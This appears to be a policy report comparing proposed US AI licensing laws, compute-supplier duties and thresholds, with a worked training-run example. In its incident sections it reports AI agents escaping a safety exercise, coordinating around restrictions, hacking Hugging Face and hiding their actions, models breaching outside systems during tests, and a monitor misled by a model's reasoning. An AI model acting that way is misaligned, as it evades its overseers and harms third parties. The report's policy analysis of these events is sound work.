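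The bills also differ in the harms they address. *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026) starts with warnings from AI executives, including Elon Musk's claim that AI and robots "will replace all jobs" and a prediction by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that AI could displace half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. To lift the moratorium, a safety law would have to address privacy, civil rights, workers' well-being and the survival of humanity. The September bill mainly addresses human survival, so passing it might not lift the March bill's moratorium.

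Sen. Bernie Sanders's office announced the moratorium in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, which cited statements about slowing down by Musk, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. Hassabis had said he would support a pause if he knew that other countries and companies were pausing too, and Amodei's support for slowing down also depended on other countries. These statements are better evidence for an international agreement than for a US-only moratorium.

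### The sponsors' case for the September bill

By September, Sanders and Casar could point to real incidents. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all acknowledged that their AI systems had broken into other companies' computers. In the most serious case, more than 1,000 OpenAI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) got onto the internet without permission, exchanged tens of thousands of messages and worked together to get around the company's restrictions. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to find out. Axios reports that the agents escaped during a safety exercise, hacked the AI company Hugging Face to find answers for their assignment, and tried to hide their actions.

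This incident is good evidence for regulating development as well as release. The agents did the damage during a test inside OpenAI, so a review limited to finished products would have come too late. The incident is weaker evidence for a permanent ban on superintelligence. Better security around tests and a duty to report escapes quickly might have prevented much of the harm, and Congress could require both without a ban. The sponsors would answer that a company that can't contain today's agents should not build much more capable ones.

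The sponsors also argue that the bill would hold companies to their own promises. According to Sanders's office, Meta and OpenAI said in 2025 that they would stop development if their models became too dangerous to operate, and Anthropic made a similar commitment in 2023. The sponsors say that none of the companies has taken meaningful steps to keep these promises. This is a fair reason to have the government decide when a pause is necessary, since a company that paused alone would lose customers to its competitors. But the companies promised to stop if their models became too dangerous, while the bill would stop all of them immediately, whether or not that had happened.

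Casar also said that advanced AI is "less regulated than the average food truck". The bill's licensing requirement is similar to the permit a food truck needs before it can open, but the comparison doesn't extend to the pause, because cities don't close all food trucks while they hire health inspectors.

ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026) quoted statements supporting the bill from Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who was speaking only for himself. Scholz thought an existential catastrophe was the most likely outcome of the current path. Amodei has since proposed legislation to slow down advanced AI, but AI safety experts warned that it would still allow dangerous progress, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts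 and Lawmakers Warn It's* (2026). Sanders and Casar were still pressing for their own bill in early December.

### Would the bill ban today's models?

Schlangen mainly objects that the precursor traits describe AI systems people already use. When the sponsors introduced the bill, they said that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can hack into computers, and both abilities are on the bill's list. Reason argues that if the sponsors are right about the models, their bill would outlaw frontier developers' current systems.

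Schlangen also cites a November 2026 estimate from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as models had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR found that most of the acceleration came from using AI in research and development. It is debatable whether a doubling means that AI "greatly" accelerates research, but the bill also covers systems that can "automate" the process, with no such qualifier.

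The objection is largely right, and the other traits make it stronger. Almost any chatbot can deceive a person if a user asks it to write a convincing lie. An AI agent that can edit its own instructions arguably modifies its own functions. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems, and he spoke enthusiastically about medical breakthroughs. But a model that helped to discover drugs might also be capable enough in chemistry to help with a weapon. The sponsors could reply that frontier models are too dangerous to keep, but they would then have to defend taking away products that many people use every day, and they could no longer accurately describe the bill as a pause on new development.

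Better drafting could solve much of this. Congress could set a minimum level for each trait, based on tests, and exempt or phase out models already in use. The Center for AI Policy's 2024 draft exempted existing systems altogether. That would have left some dangerous models available, but it would not have made their owners criminals as soon as the law took effect.

If the six traits are only examples, the phrase "could lead to" would also leave developers guessing which other abilities might eventually lead to superintelligence. Courts can strike down a criminal law that is too vague for people to know what it forbids. The bill also uses the term "recursive self-improvement", meaning AI that repeatedly builds better AI, once and doesn't define it. Casar wants to introduce a narrower bill on recursive self-improvement in the next Congress, and that bill would need a workable definition.

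Schlangen is less convincing in complaining that the bill would punish systems for what they could do instead of for harm they have done. Governments restrict who may possess explosives and dangerous pathogens before anyone gets hurt, and any license works the same way.

### Would a permanent ban go too far?

Gary Marcus, who had asked the Senate for an AI agency when he testified beside Altman in 2023, opposed the bill on the day the sponsors announced it. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) objected to a ban that was permanent and that the United States would adopt alone. He still wanted an agency and thought a temporary pause might be necessary, perhaps for several years, until people had much better ideas about how to regulate AI systems and make them behave as intended.

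He was responding to the September 3 version, which would have banned systems that merely matched human abilities. The introduced bill sets a higher threshold, but its ban is still permanent. A later Congress could repeal it, but that would be difficult, and until then even a researcher with strong evidence that a superintelligent system was safe could not apply for an exception under the ban the sponsors describe. The Center for AI Policy's draft would have let its agency approve the most dangerous class of systems if a developer met extremely demanding conditions. That approach would answer Marcus's objection without allowing much more in the near term. Even Scholz's endorsement was more limited than the ban, since he called it a positive change "for the foreseeable future".

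The bill would have the new department work with the State Department to seek international agreements against superintelligence, and Sanders urged President Trump to negotiate limits with China's president, Xi Jinping. The ban and the pause would apply even without an agreement. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, opposed a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement. He argued that no other industry is allowed to rely on voluntary commitments based on its own tolerance for risk. This is a good argument for binding rules, but it doesn't address the concern that other countries would keep developing advanced AI.

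The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group that also worries about superintelligence, declined to endorse the ban. Its chief executive, Brendan Steinhauser, told Roll Call that the sponsors deserved credit for taking the danger seriously, but he wanted "a more measured approach". Earlier in September he had called for an enforceable and verifiable deal between Trump and Xi.

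## What chip sellers, cloud companies and data-center owners would have to do

None of the proposals expressly requires compute suppliers to turn away developers who lack a license. They differ in what suppliers would have to find out and report, and in how easily officials could add that requirement later. The table compares them and includes Microsoft's 2023 plan, which would have required more of data centers than most of the bills would.

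| Proposal | Who needs permission, and for what | Threshold | Suppliers with duties | Which duties | Who could be punished |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft plan, 2023 | Developers, to build or release; data-center operators, to operate | No figure | AI data-center operators | Identify some customers; perhaps report large runs; stop AI that controls infrastructure if it fails | Not specified |
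| Blumenthal-Hawley framework, 2023 | Developers of advanced or high-risk models; timing unclear | None | None | None | AI companies, mainly through lawsuits |
| Center for AI Policy's model law, 2024 | Developers, to train, hold weights and release; hardware operators, for high-concern work | Filing from 10^24 operations; permits depend on abilities and closeness to the frontier | Chip traders, cloud providers, data-center owners | Report every chip transfer; identify customers; refuse if a permit requires it; stop in an emergency | Individuals (10 to 25 years for the worst breaches); chip traders who fail to file |
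| Romney group's framework, April 2024 | Developers, to release | More than 10^26 operations | Chip sellers and cloud providers with large customers | Identify and vet customers; report large purchases or use | Not specified |
| Romney group's bill (S. 5616), December 2024 | Nobody, but an official may prohibit a release | More than 10^26 operations; data centers at 10^20 a second | Chip sellers, cloud providers, data-center owners | Identify foreign customers and report risky ones; owners report their sites | Anyone who knowingly releases a prohibited model (up to 10 years); developers and suppliers (up to $1 million a day) |
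| Center for AI Policy's revision, 2025 | Developers, to release | $1 billion in training costs | Chip wholesalers, largest data centers | Wholesalers report sales; data centers identify customers | Developers, through lawsuits over very large disasters |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill (S. 2938), 2025 | Nobody, but developers must join a testing program | More than 10^26 operations | None | None | Developers (at least $1 million a day) |
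| Sanders-Casar bill, 2026 | Companies that build or sell advanced AI, with separate approval for each release | 10^25 operations or more | None stated | None stated | Individuals (up to 20 years); companies ("corporate death penalty") |

### Where the proposals differ most

The strictest license and the most explicit supplier duties are in different bills. The Sanders-Casar bill would require permission to train, but Sanders and Casar's summary lists no duties for chip sellers, cloud providers or data-center owners. S. 5616 has duties for all three, but it creates no license for them to check. Even if both bills passed, suppliers would not have to check most of the companies that needed a charter under the Sanders-Casar bill, because those companies would be American and S. 5616's customer checks cover only foreigners.

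Under some proposals, officials could add a duty to refuse without going back to Congress. The agency in the Center for AI Policy's 2024 draft could make it a condition of a hardware permit, and the Sanders-Casar department might impose it on cloud providers that needed charters of their own. S. 5616 lets the under secretary of commerce demand more information than the bill lists, but only "when transacting with foreign persons", so a rule about American developers would require a new law. S. 2938 and the 2023 framework put no duties on suppliers that officials could expand.

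The penalties for suppliers may be too small to deter violations. At an assumed price of $2 an hour for each chip, a provider renting out 100,000 chips would take in $4.8 million a day. S. 5616's maximum fine is $1 million a day, so the provider could ignore its duties and still keep most of that revenue. A large company would also have to consider its reputation and government contracts.

S. 5616 defines a data center as "a set of physically co-located machines", so the duty to report a site probably falls on whoever owns the machines, not on a company that owns only the building. An owner could avoid this duty by splitting the machines between two distant sites, each just below the limit. Developers can still train one model across several sites, as Google did with its first Gemini Ultra model in 2023.

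### A training run of 30 days

Suppose Northmere rents an entire data center exactly at S. 5616's limit of 10^20 operations a second. If each chip performs 10^15 operations a second, roughly the speed of an H100, the data center has 100,000 chips. At full speed, the chips would perform 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or 11.6 days. But chips spend much of a training run waiting for data and for each other. If Northmere gets 40% of the theoretical speed, the same work takes 29 days.

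S. 5616 and S. 2938 apply only above 10^26 operations, so suppose the run lasts 30 days and ends at about 1.04 × 10^26. It would pass 10^24 operations, where filing starts under the 2024 model law, after about seven hours, and the Sanders-Casar threshold of 10^25 after 2.9 days. Northmere would have to comply before reaching these thresholds, because it knows from the start how long it plans to train.

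Before the run, the 2024 model law would require the most. A general-purpose model of this size would very probably fall into Tier 3, so the data center would need a hardware permit and Northmere a training permit. The agency could take 60 days to process the application, twice as long as the run. Under the Sanders-Casar bill, Northmere could not start at all during the pause. Afterward it would need a charter and have to submit a plan, as Roll Call reports, but no stated rule would make the cloud provider ask for either. Microsoft's plan would require licenses for both companies and advance notice of the run. Under the Romney group's framework, Northmere would notify the government, and the provider would vet Northmere and report the large order. The Blumenthal-Hawley framework might require Northmere to hold a license before the run, or only before release.

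The remaining proposals would let the provider hand over the chips almost at once. Under S. 5616, the provider would already have reported its name and the site's location, and it would not have to check Northmere because Northmere is an American company. Northmere would have to meet security and red-teaming standards. S. 2938 would require Northmere to join the testing program but would impose no requirements on the provider.

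At $2 an hour, Northmere's rent for the whole run would be $144 million, far below the $1 billion floor in the center's 2025 revision. Unless salaries, failed experiments and other expenses made up the difference, Northmere would need no permit at any stage. Its provider would still have to check its identity if the site counted as one of the largest data centers.

During the training run, most suppliers would have little left to do. Under the 2024 model law, officials could suspend Northmere's permit in an emergency and restrict its access to the hardware, which the provider might have to cut off. The Sanders-Casar department would monitor the model, presumably with the provider's help. Under Microsoft's plan or the Romney group's framework, the provider's report of heavy use might reach officials before the run ended. S. 2938 would let the Energy Department ask Northmere for information,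 arguably even before the model was complete. The Blumenthal-Hawley framework would let the oversight body audit Northmere, but not through the provider. Under S. 5616, Northmere would have to keep following the standards, but no official would need to know about the run. The 2025 revision has no separate permit for this stage.

If Northmere stopped the run after 26 days, the total would be 9 × 10^25 operations, and neither S. 5616 nor S. 2938 would apply to the model. Both would apply if the run continued for three more days.

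After the training run, the 2024 model law would require Northmere to get permits for the weights and for release. The Romney group's framework would require a license, and the Sanders-Casar bill would require final approval. Microsoft's plan would also require a license for release, and the Blumenthal-Hawley framework probably would too. Under S. 5616, Northmere would test the model itself and notify the government, which could then take up to 90 days to review it, compared with the 30 days it took to train. S. 2938 would require Northmere to give the testers whatever they requested, but they could not block the release because of the results. The 2025 revision would require an audit and a deployment permit only if the project had cost more than $1 billion.

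Northmere would still need many chips to run the model for customers, so its provider could in principle check for a license again then. The 2024 model law's criteria for a weights permit come closest to requiring this check.

### How numerical precision changes the count

The figures above assume 16-bit arithmetic. A chip stores each number in a fixed quantity of bits, and using fewer bits makes the arithmetic faster but less precise. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second with 16-bit numbers and twice as many with 8-bit numbers. The Chinese company DeepSeek used 8-bit arithmetic for much of the training of its V3 model in 2024.

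S. 5616 doesn't specify the precision of the operations it counts, which are "integer or floating-point operations" for data centers and "operations" for models. Congress Docket describes S. 2938's threshold as also covering integer or floating-point operations. An integer operation uses whole numbers, while a floating-point operation can also handle fractions and very large or small values. Read literally, both bills count a rough 8-bit multiplication the same as a precise 64-bit one.

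Which data centers S. 5616 covers depends heavily on how chip speed is measured. It takes 100,000 H100s to reach the bill's limit if speed is measured in 16-bit arithmetic, but 50,000 in 8-bit. Nvidia also advertises twice the 8-bit speed, which the chip can reach only if half the numbers in certain calculations are zeros that it can skip. At that speed, 25,000 chips would reach the limit. Because the bill refers to a "theoretical maximum", officials could argue for the 25,000 figure, and the owner of 40,000 H100s would not know whether to report them.

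The number of operations in Northmere's run depends mainly on the size of the model and the amount of training data. Lower-precision arithmetic can shorten the run without changing that number. If Northmere used 8-bit arithmetic and still reached 40% of the theoretical speed, it could finish in 15 days, or in 30 days with half the chips. A provider that assumed 16-bit arithmetic would then estimate only half the true number of operations.

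Export controls already partly solve this problem by scoring chips as operations per second multiplied by the number of bits, so an H100 gets about the same score in 16-bit and 8-bit arithmetic. S. 5616 uses the same export categories to decide which chips it covers, and it could have used the score for data centers too. The score would work less well for models, because an 8-bit run would count only half as much as a 16-bit run with the same number of operations, even though the two models might be almost equally capable.

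### What a supplier can see

A cloud provider knows who pays for an account and how many chips the customer uses for how many hours. It can usually also measure the power the machines draw and the traffic between them. From Northmere's 72 million chip-hours, the provider could work out that the run took no more than 2.6 × 10^26 operations in 16-bit arithmetic, or 5.2 × 10^26 in 8-bit. The true total was 1.04 × 10^26. Chip-hours thus give only an upper limit, and the provider has to estimate the actual number of operations.

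A company that trained nothing and spent the month answering customers' questions could have the same computing bill. Heim and colleagues thought that providers could probably distinguish large-scale training from other uses. Network traffic helps, because chips that train a model together exchange results at regular intervals. But developers now also make heavy use of reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many attempts at a task and the developer's software rewards the good ones. Producing these attempts uses chips in much the same way as serving customers, so a provider could miss that part of the training. S. 5616 does not specify whether the computing used to produce them counts toward the total.

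A provider also can't see what its customer does elsewhere. Northmere could train for ten days with one provider, copy the unfinished model to a second and continue there, then do the same with a third. Each provider would see about 3.5 × 10^25 operations, roughly a third of the threshold in S. 5616. The law would still apply to Northmere because the threshold is based on the total, but no single provider would have reason to think that it did.

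Heim and colleagues proposed standardized reporting, which would probably affect few customers. If providers had to report any customer that used enough compute for 10^25 operations, the threshold would be about 7 million chip-hours, which would cost $14 million to rent at $2 an hour. Northmere would have to split its work among at least eleven providers to stay below the threshold at each one. It could also rent through subsidiaries, so officials would have to add up the reports and find out which customers had the same owner. Officials would also receive reports on large chatbot services, but they could rule most of these out with a few questions.

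Chip sellers and data-center owners know less than cloud companies about what their customers do. A chip seller knows who bought its chips and how many, but not how the buyer uses them, and it may lose track of them after a resale. A data-center landlord may know only the tenant's name and how much electricity the building uses. These suppliers could realistically be required to identify their customers, but not to stop a particular training run.

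### When the developer owns the data center

Supplier checks add very little if Northmere buys the 100,000 chips and builds its own data center. A customer check would confirm only Northmere's identity, and a duty to refuse unlicensed customers would add nothing to the license requirement. The government would also lose an outside source of information about the run, as it usually would with Google, Meta and SpaceX, which mostly develop their models on equipment they own.

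S. 5616's list of sites would be more useful here than for rented chips, because the listed owner would also be the developer and officials would know whom to question. But the bill gives them no express power to enter the building. It lets the new office create ways to verify that developers follow cybersecurity standards, which might support an inspection of Northmere's locks and networks, but probably not of its training runs.

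Officials could use chip records to estimate how much computing power Northmere could put into training. If it owned 5,000 H100s and rented none, it would need well over a year to perform 10^26 operations in 16-bit arithmetic at 40% of full speed, so officials could concentrate on larger owners. Google does not buy the chips it designs from a seller like Nvidia, so records of those chips would have to start when they are manufactured or imported. The center's 2024 draft covers anyone who receives a chip, so it would probably cover Google's. Under its 2025 revision, only wholesalers would report sales, so Google's chips could be missed. Even complete records could not show whether an owner with enough chips had trained a model.

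To find that out, the government would need inspectors, who could count the chips, compare the data center's logs with Northmere's training plan, and look for machines missing from the logs. If Northmere kept copies of the model from several points in the run, the inspectors could also repeat a short stretch of training from one copy and check that it led to the next. This would take a small fraction of the original compute, but it would require access to the code, data and weights. Northmere would reasonably want the inspectors to work on its premises so that they didn't take away anything a thief could use.

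A run of only 30 days could end before an occasional inspection took place. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations inspectors permanently at US nuclear power plants, and there are few enough large AI sites to do something similar. All the chips Nvidia had sold worldwide by the end of 2025 would fill about 130 data centers of this size, and many of those chips were in smaller data centers. Companies have added a lot of capacity since then, but AI inspectors would still have far fewer sites to cover than food-factory inspectors do.

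In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI (2025) propose a treaty enforced by tracking chips and checking how they are used. MIRI also commented on the Romney group's framework. A domestic law would be easier to enforce than a treaty between governments that distrust each other, because American officials could also issue subpoenas, protect whistleblowers and prosecute companies for false records. A developer determined to hide a training run could still leave some of its chips out of its records, though the electricity supply for 100,000 chips would be hard to conceal.

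### Earlier attempts in Washington and California

Federal officials have already tried to collect some of this information. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents wide powers over industry for national defense. Developers had to report training above 10^26 operations, along with their security measures and red-teaming results. Anyone who acquired or possessed a computing cluster of 10^20 operations a second had to report its location and total computing power. S. 5616 later used the same two thresholds but would not require owners to report a site's total computing power, so officials would learn less about hardware than under the order.

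In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a permanent rule requiring companies to report every quarter. The Center for AI Policy supported the rule in October and urged Congress to authorize the reports explicitly. That advice was sound because a president can cancel a predecessor's executive order, and President Trump revoked Biden's on January 20, 2025, before the department had adopted the rule.

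The department's January 2024 proposal on foreign cloud customers, which CDT and others objected to on privacy grounds, went further than any of the bills' customer checks. It would have let the department order providers to close or restrict accounts belonging to particular foreigners or to customers in particular countries. Providers would have had to refuse service because of a government order rather than a missing license, and this duty would not have applied to American developers.

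The proposal was based partly on an order that Trump had signed in January 2021 to stop foreign hackers from using American clouds. The proposal's requirement to report foreign customers' AI training came from Biden's order. The department had not adopted the rule when Biden left office. The revocation of Biden's order removed the basis for the AI reports but left the 2021 order in place.

The Trump administration has since used export controls to restrict access to finished models. On June 12, 2026, it issued a directive that blocked people who are not US citizens from Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI laws by the Washington think tank CSIS. The directive did not cover computing power for training, but it shows that the government can sometimes restrict whom a company serves without a new statute.

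California came closer to making cloud providers check American developers. Its legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024, with duties for operators of computing clusters capable of at least 10^20 operations a second. Before a customer used enough compute to train a model covered by the bill, the operator would have had to record the customer's identity, means of payment and business purpose, and assess whether the customer intended to train such a model. The operator would also have had to check again each time the customer returned for that much compute, keep records for the state attorney general, and be able to promptly shut down all the resources a customer was using to train or run models.

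Northmere's provider would have had to do all this even though Northmere is American. SB 1047's customer checks, unlike S. 5616's, applied only to very large users, so a student renting one server would have been exempt. SB 1047 did not create a license to train, so the provider would have had no license to ask for and no general duty to refuse service. But if Congress had later created one, providers would already have had a procedure for deciding which customers needed it.

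Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. His message mainly criticized the bill for regulating models by their size and cost, and did not single out its duties for operators of computing clusters. SB 53, which he signed a year later, still omitted those duties. It applies only to developers, as does New York's RAISE Act, according to CSIS. A cloud provider in California therefore has no duty under SB 53 to ask whether a customer is training a frontier model, or to be able to shut that model down. CSIS also found that the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan and New York lack SB 1047's requirement that developers be able to shut down their own models.

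## Whether the case for licensing through compute holds

The argument for licensing AI through compute comes from research published in 2023 and 2024, when only a handful of companies could train frontier models. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) builds on that research, and suggests that companies might get the latest chips only if they accept government oversight of their training. The argument has four premises:

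1. Dangerous abilities follow training compute closely enough for a threshold to pick out the models that matter.
2. The government has to prevent harm before training or release, because lawsuits and penalties come too late.
3. A federal agency could set license conditions that are worth enforcing.
4. The gains outweigh the costs to new companies, open models, privacy and competition with China.

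Requiring a license to train, and requiring suppliers to enforce it, makes sense only if all four hold. A lighter rule, such as a duty to report accidents, could be worth having even if some of them do not.

### Does danger follow training compute?

In 2023 the companies that spent the most on training generally had the strongest models, and later evidence partly supports the link. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that much of the recent progress on advanced benchmarks had required models that cost more to run. The paper did not study training costs, but its finding suggests that new abilities still tend to appear first at companies with a lot of computing power.

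Once one model has an ability, the price of that ability falls quickly, by 13-fold a year according to a September 2026 estimate from Epoch AI. This figure probably overstates how quickly a compute threshold would become outdated, because prices also fall when chips get cheaper or companies accept lower profits, neither of which changes the number of operations in a training run.

*The Closing Window* (Barnett 2026) cites estimates that algorithmic progress cuts the compute needed to reach a given level of ability by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. Suppose that training a model that can help make a biological weapon takes 10^26 operations today. Two years later, a developer could reach the same ability with about 10^25 operations at the slow rate, or about 3 × 10^22 at the fast one. At $2 an hour for an H100 running at 40% of full speed, renting the chips would cost about $15 million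 in the first case and less than $40,000 in the second. A regulator could deal with the first case by lowering the licensing threshold, but in the second, too many people could afford the chips for any agency to license them all.

Barnett works at MIRI and wants governments to keep the option of restraining AI. He concedes that compute-based rules would probably become unworkable if algorithms kept improving until a single consumer chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model.

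Developers can also get more out of a finished model by using more compute when it runs, for instance by letting it reason for longer or by generating many answers and choosing the best. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of an ability that takes 10^26 operations of training in a model that answers in a single pass, but only 10^24 in one that makes many attempts. The second model would be far below the threshold in the Romney group's bill. Barnett's partial reply is that if dangerous results require a great deal of compute when the model runs, the work may be possible only in large data centers that officials would already be monitoring.

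Distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one, takes even less computing power. *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) puts the compute needed to distill one small model at about 622 chip-hours, compared with an estimated 1.2 million to train a model of that size from scratch. The comparison leaves out the compute needed to train the stronger model first.

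Small models have also improved quickly. *Small models, big threats* (2026) used data on more than 5,000 models and found that the model size needed for a competitive score had fallen by as much as ten times in a year. The compute needed for training may have fallen by less, because developers can train a small model for longer. But a smaller model needs less hardware to run, and many of the harmful campaigns the study simulated would run on consumer machines. Epoch AI found in 2025 that the best open models that could run on a consumer graphics chip trailed the frontier by a year or less.

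Most of this evidence is about how an ability spreads after one company has reached it. Compute still predicts fairly well where a new general ability will appear first, but it is a bad guide to who will have it a year later. A license could give the government some control over the first dangerous model and time to prepare for the copies, but it could not keep the ability rare.

Compute may be a poor measure of how dangerous specialized models are. When Governor Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047, he warned that smaller, specialized models might prove as dangerous as the ones the bill covered, or more so. S. 5616 has the same weakness, because it covers even models designed for bioengineering only if they meet its compute threshold.

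Supporters of thresholds answer that officials can revise them. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) recommends regular expert panels and cites the European Union, where the European Commission can update the AI Act's thresholds without going back to the full Parliament. The EU's AI Office can also designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, according to CSIS. Under S. 5616 and S. 2938, by contrast, Congress would have to approve every change.

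But lowering a threshold brings in more companies. CSIS reports that in May 2026 Epoch AI was tracking three models above 10^26 operations (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5) and around fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. A threshold of 10^25 would cover about six times as many of these models. The true numbers are probably higher, because developers often keep their compute secret. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that existing regimes have no independent technical way to check the figures developers report.

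Supporters also disagree about where to set the limit. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements on AI, four of which would cap training compute for everyone, at levels ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 operations. This thousandfold gap partly reflects different attitudes to risk, but it also shows how little anyone knows about the amount of compute at which models become dangerous.

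Testing directly for dangerous abilities would avoid the problem, but only for a license to release a model, because the model has to exist before it can be tested. Ansari's sensible compromise uses compute as a first screen, as the Center for AI Policy's 2024 draft does, and leaves what happens after training to other rules. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Newsom commissioned after his veto, acknowledges that any useful threshold will be a compromise between what deserves scrutiny and what officials can measure.

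### Prevention and the 2026 incidents

The second premise is strongest for models that could cause a catastrophe. Barnett explains that a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run, and that the weights of the top open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Once such a model exists, its developer may be unable to prove it has deleted every copy. A court could award damages after a disaster, but it could not recover the weights, and the damages might exceed the developer's assets.

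Opponents of licensing can reply that liability also works in advance, because a company that expects to pay for harm has a reason to prevent it. Stan reports that the Senate draft of September 2026 includes both a duty of care for AI companies and the power to block unsafe models. Licensing and liability are compatible. In 2023 the Center for AI Policy supported licensing and also wanted developers to pay for any disaster that caused more than $100 million in damage, without victims having to prove carelessness.

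Victims also can't sue unless they know that someone has harmed them. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 30, 2026) disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organizations. Anthropic had reached two of them, and neither had noticed. It later found a fourth incident, from January. In all four, Anthropic was testing the models' hacking skills and had told them that they had no internet access, but a setup error had left them connected. One of the models, Claude Mythos 5, published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed.

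Google has also disclosed that its Gemini model hacked three companies during testing in May, according to *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, from the research institute LawAI. But the breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents is the best evidence on whether officials could have acted in time.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the incident to training research models that the company did not intend to release. On May 12 an agent left a note for other agents in a shared software store, although they were supposed to work separately. On May 26 an agent got onto the internet without permission. An internal team saw some of this activity in late May, but the managers who responded to a related outage in July did not understand its significance. The agents found Hugging Face passwords on July 10 and broke into its servers over the next few days. OpenAI's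 security alert came on July 19.

A license required only for release would not have applied to the research model mainly responsible, because OpenAI never planned to release it. It would have applied to Mythos 5 eventually, but that break-in happened during the kind of test a reviewer would want to see. A review before release could lead developers to run more dangerous tests, unless the rules also required them to isolate the test machines.

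A license to train might have covered all of these models, depending on the threshold. OpenAI said only that its research model was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. None of the models that OpenAI and Anthropic named in their accounts is among the three that Epoch AI was tracking above 10^26 operations, so it is unclear whether a threshold at that level would have covered them. The Sanders-Casar threshold of 10^25 operations very probably would have covered them.

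But a license alone would not have prevented the breach. OpenAI has more money and expertise than almost any other applicant, so an agency would probably have granted it a license, and the agents could still have behaved the same way. The license's conditions might have helped. Under the 2024 model law, the agency would have scored OpenAI's measures to keep the model from escaping, and the Sanders-Casar department would have monitored the model during development. If OpenAI had been required to report unauthorized internet access, officials could have learned of the problem about six weeks before the agents reached Hugging Face.

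Congress could create that duty without a license. State laws already require developers to report some incidents, but according to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), the laws in California, New York and Illinois arguably did not cover this breach. Three of the laws' four categories of reportable incident require actual harm, such as an injury. The fourth requires a model to deceive its developer in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI did report the breach to the EU's AI Office, according to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*. In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, sought to add rules on containing models to a House bill called the FRONTIER Act (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*).

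Obligations on compute suppliers would have made the least difference. In each run in Anthropic's incidents, a single copy of Claude worked for about 10 to 34 hours. A cloud provider would have had no reason to notice so little activity among everything else Anthropic was doing.

The incidents therefore support rules for development and internal use, but they are weak evidence for a license and weaker evidence for enforcing one through compute. They also caused limited damage. Supporters of licensing can fairly say that the next models will be more capable, but that is a forecast, not something the incidents show.

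### What an agency could enforce

Any agency that licensed models would have to rely on safety tests, and the 2026 incidents exposed serious gaps in them. Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release checks had not warned it of misbehavior this severe. In a simulation it later built of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, misbehaved about 30% of the time. An agency would have to decide whether 30% was low enough for a license, and Anthropic is unsure how well the simulation predicts real-world behavior.

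Drug regulation shows what an agency can do before anyone knows whether a product is safe. A company must send the FDA its plan before testing a new drug on people, and it can generally start after 30 days unless the agency puts the trial on hold. The FDA checks that the trial will protect participants, for example by starting with a low dose and monitoring them for side effects, though it cannot yet know whether the drug works.

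An AI agency could judge a plan for a dangerous test in much the same way, by asking whether the test machines were connected to the internet, who would watch the model while it worked, and what would make them stop the test. Anthropic believes that its four incidents would not have happened if the machines had been isolated as intended, so a fairly simple inspection might have prevented them. OpenAI's agents were harder to contain because they exploited previously unknown software flaws, so an agency would have needed to require live monitoring as well as isolation.

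The comparison with drugs is less helpful at the approval stage. The FDA relies on controlled trials in patients who resemble the people who will later take the drug. AI developers have nothing as dependable, and Anthropic says that designing tests that represent a model's behavior in ordinary use is an open research problem. Conditions for containing, monitoring and securing models would be worth enforcing now, but no one knows enough for an agency to certify a frontier model as safe.

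Enforcing even the simpler conditions would take considerable resources. In its search for other incidents, Anthropic scanned about 481 million records of its models' work and used Claude to review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious. A small office like the one in the Romney group's bill would have to use AI for such a search, possibly a model made by the company under investigation. AI monitors can also make mistakes. Anthropic found that one of its new monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat the targets as simulated.

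Government testers have had trouble too. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorized actions on the live internet during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, which had deliberately given the model internet access. Still, a US agency would have existing agreements to build on. CSIS reports that the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already has agreements with Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI to test models before release.

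Another concern is capture, in which an agency comes to serve the companies it is supposed to regulate. CSIS found that largely the same companies, including Meta, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, advised officials on all the state and international frameworks it compared. California and New York dropped mandatory outside evaluations from their bills amid industry opposition. This is evidence that companies can weaken rules, but critics of licensing more often fear that large companies will support strict rules because smaller competitors can't afford to comply.

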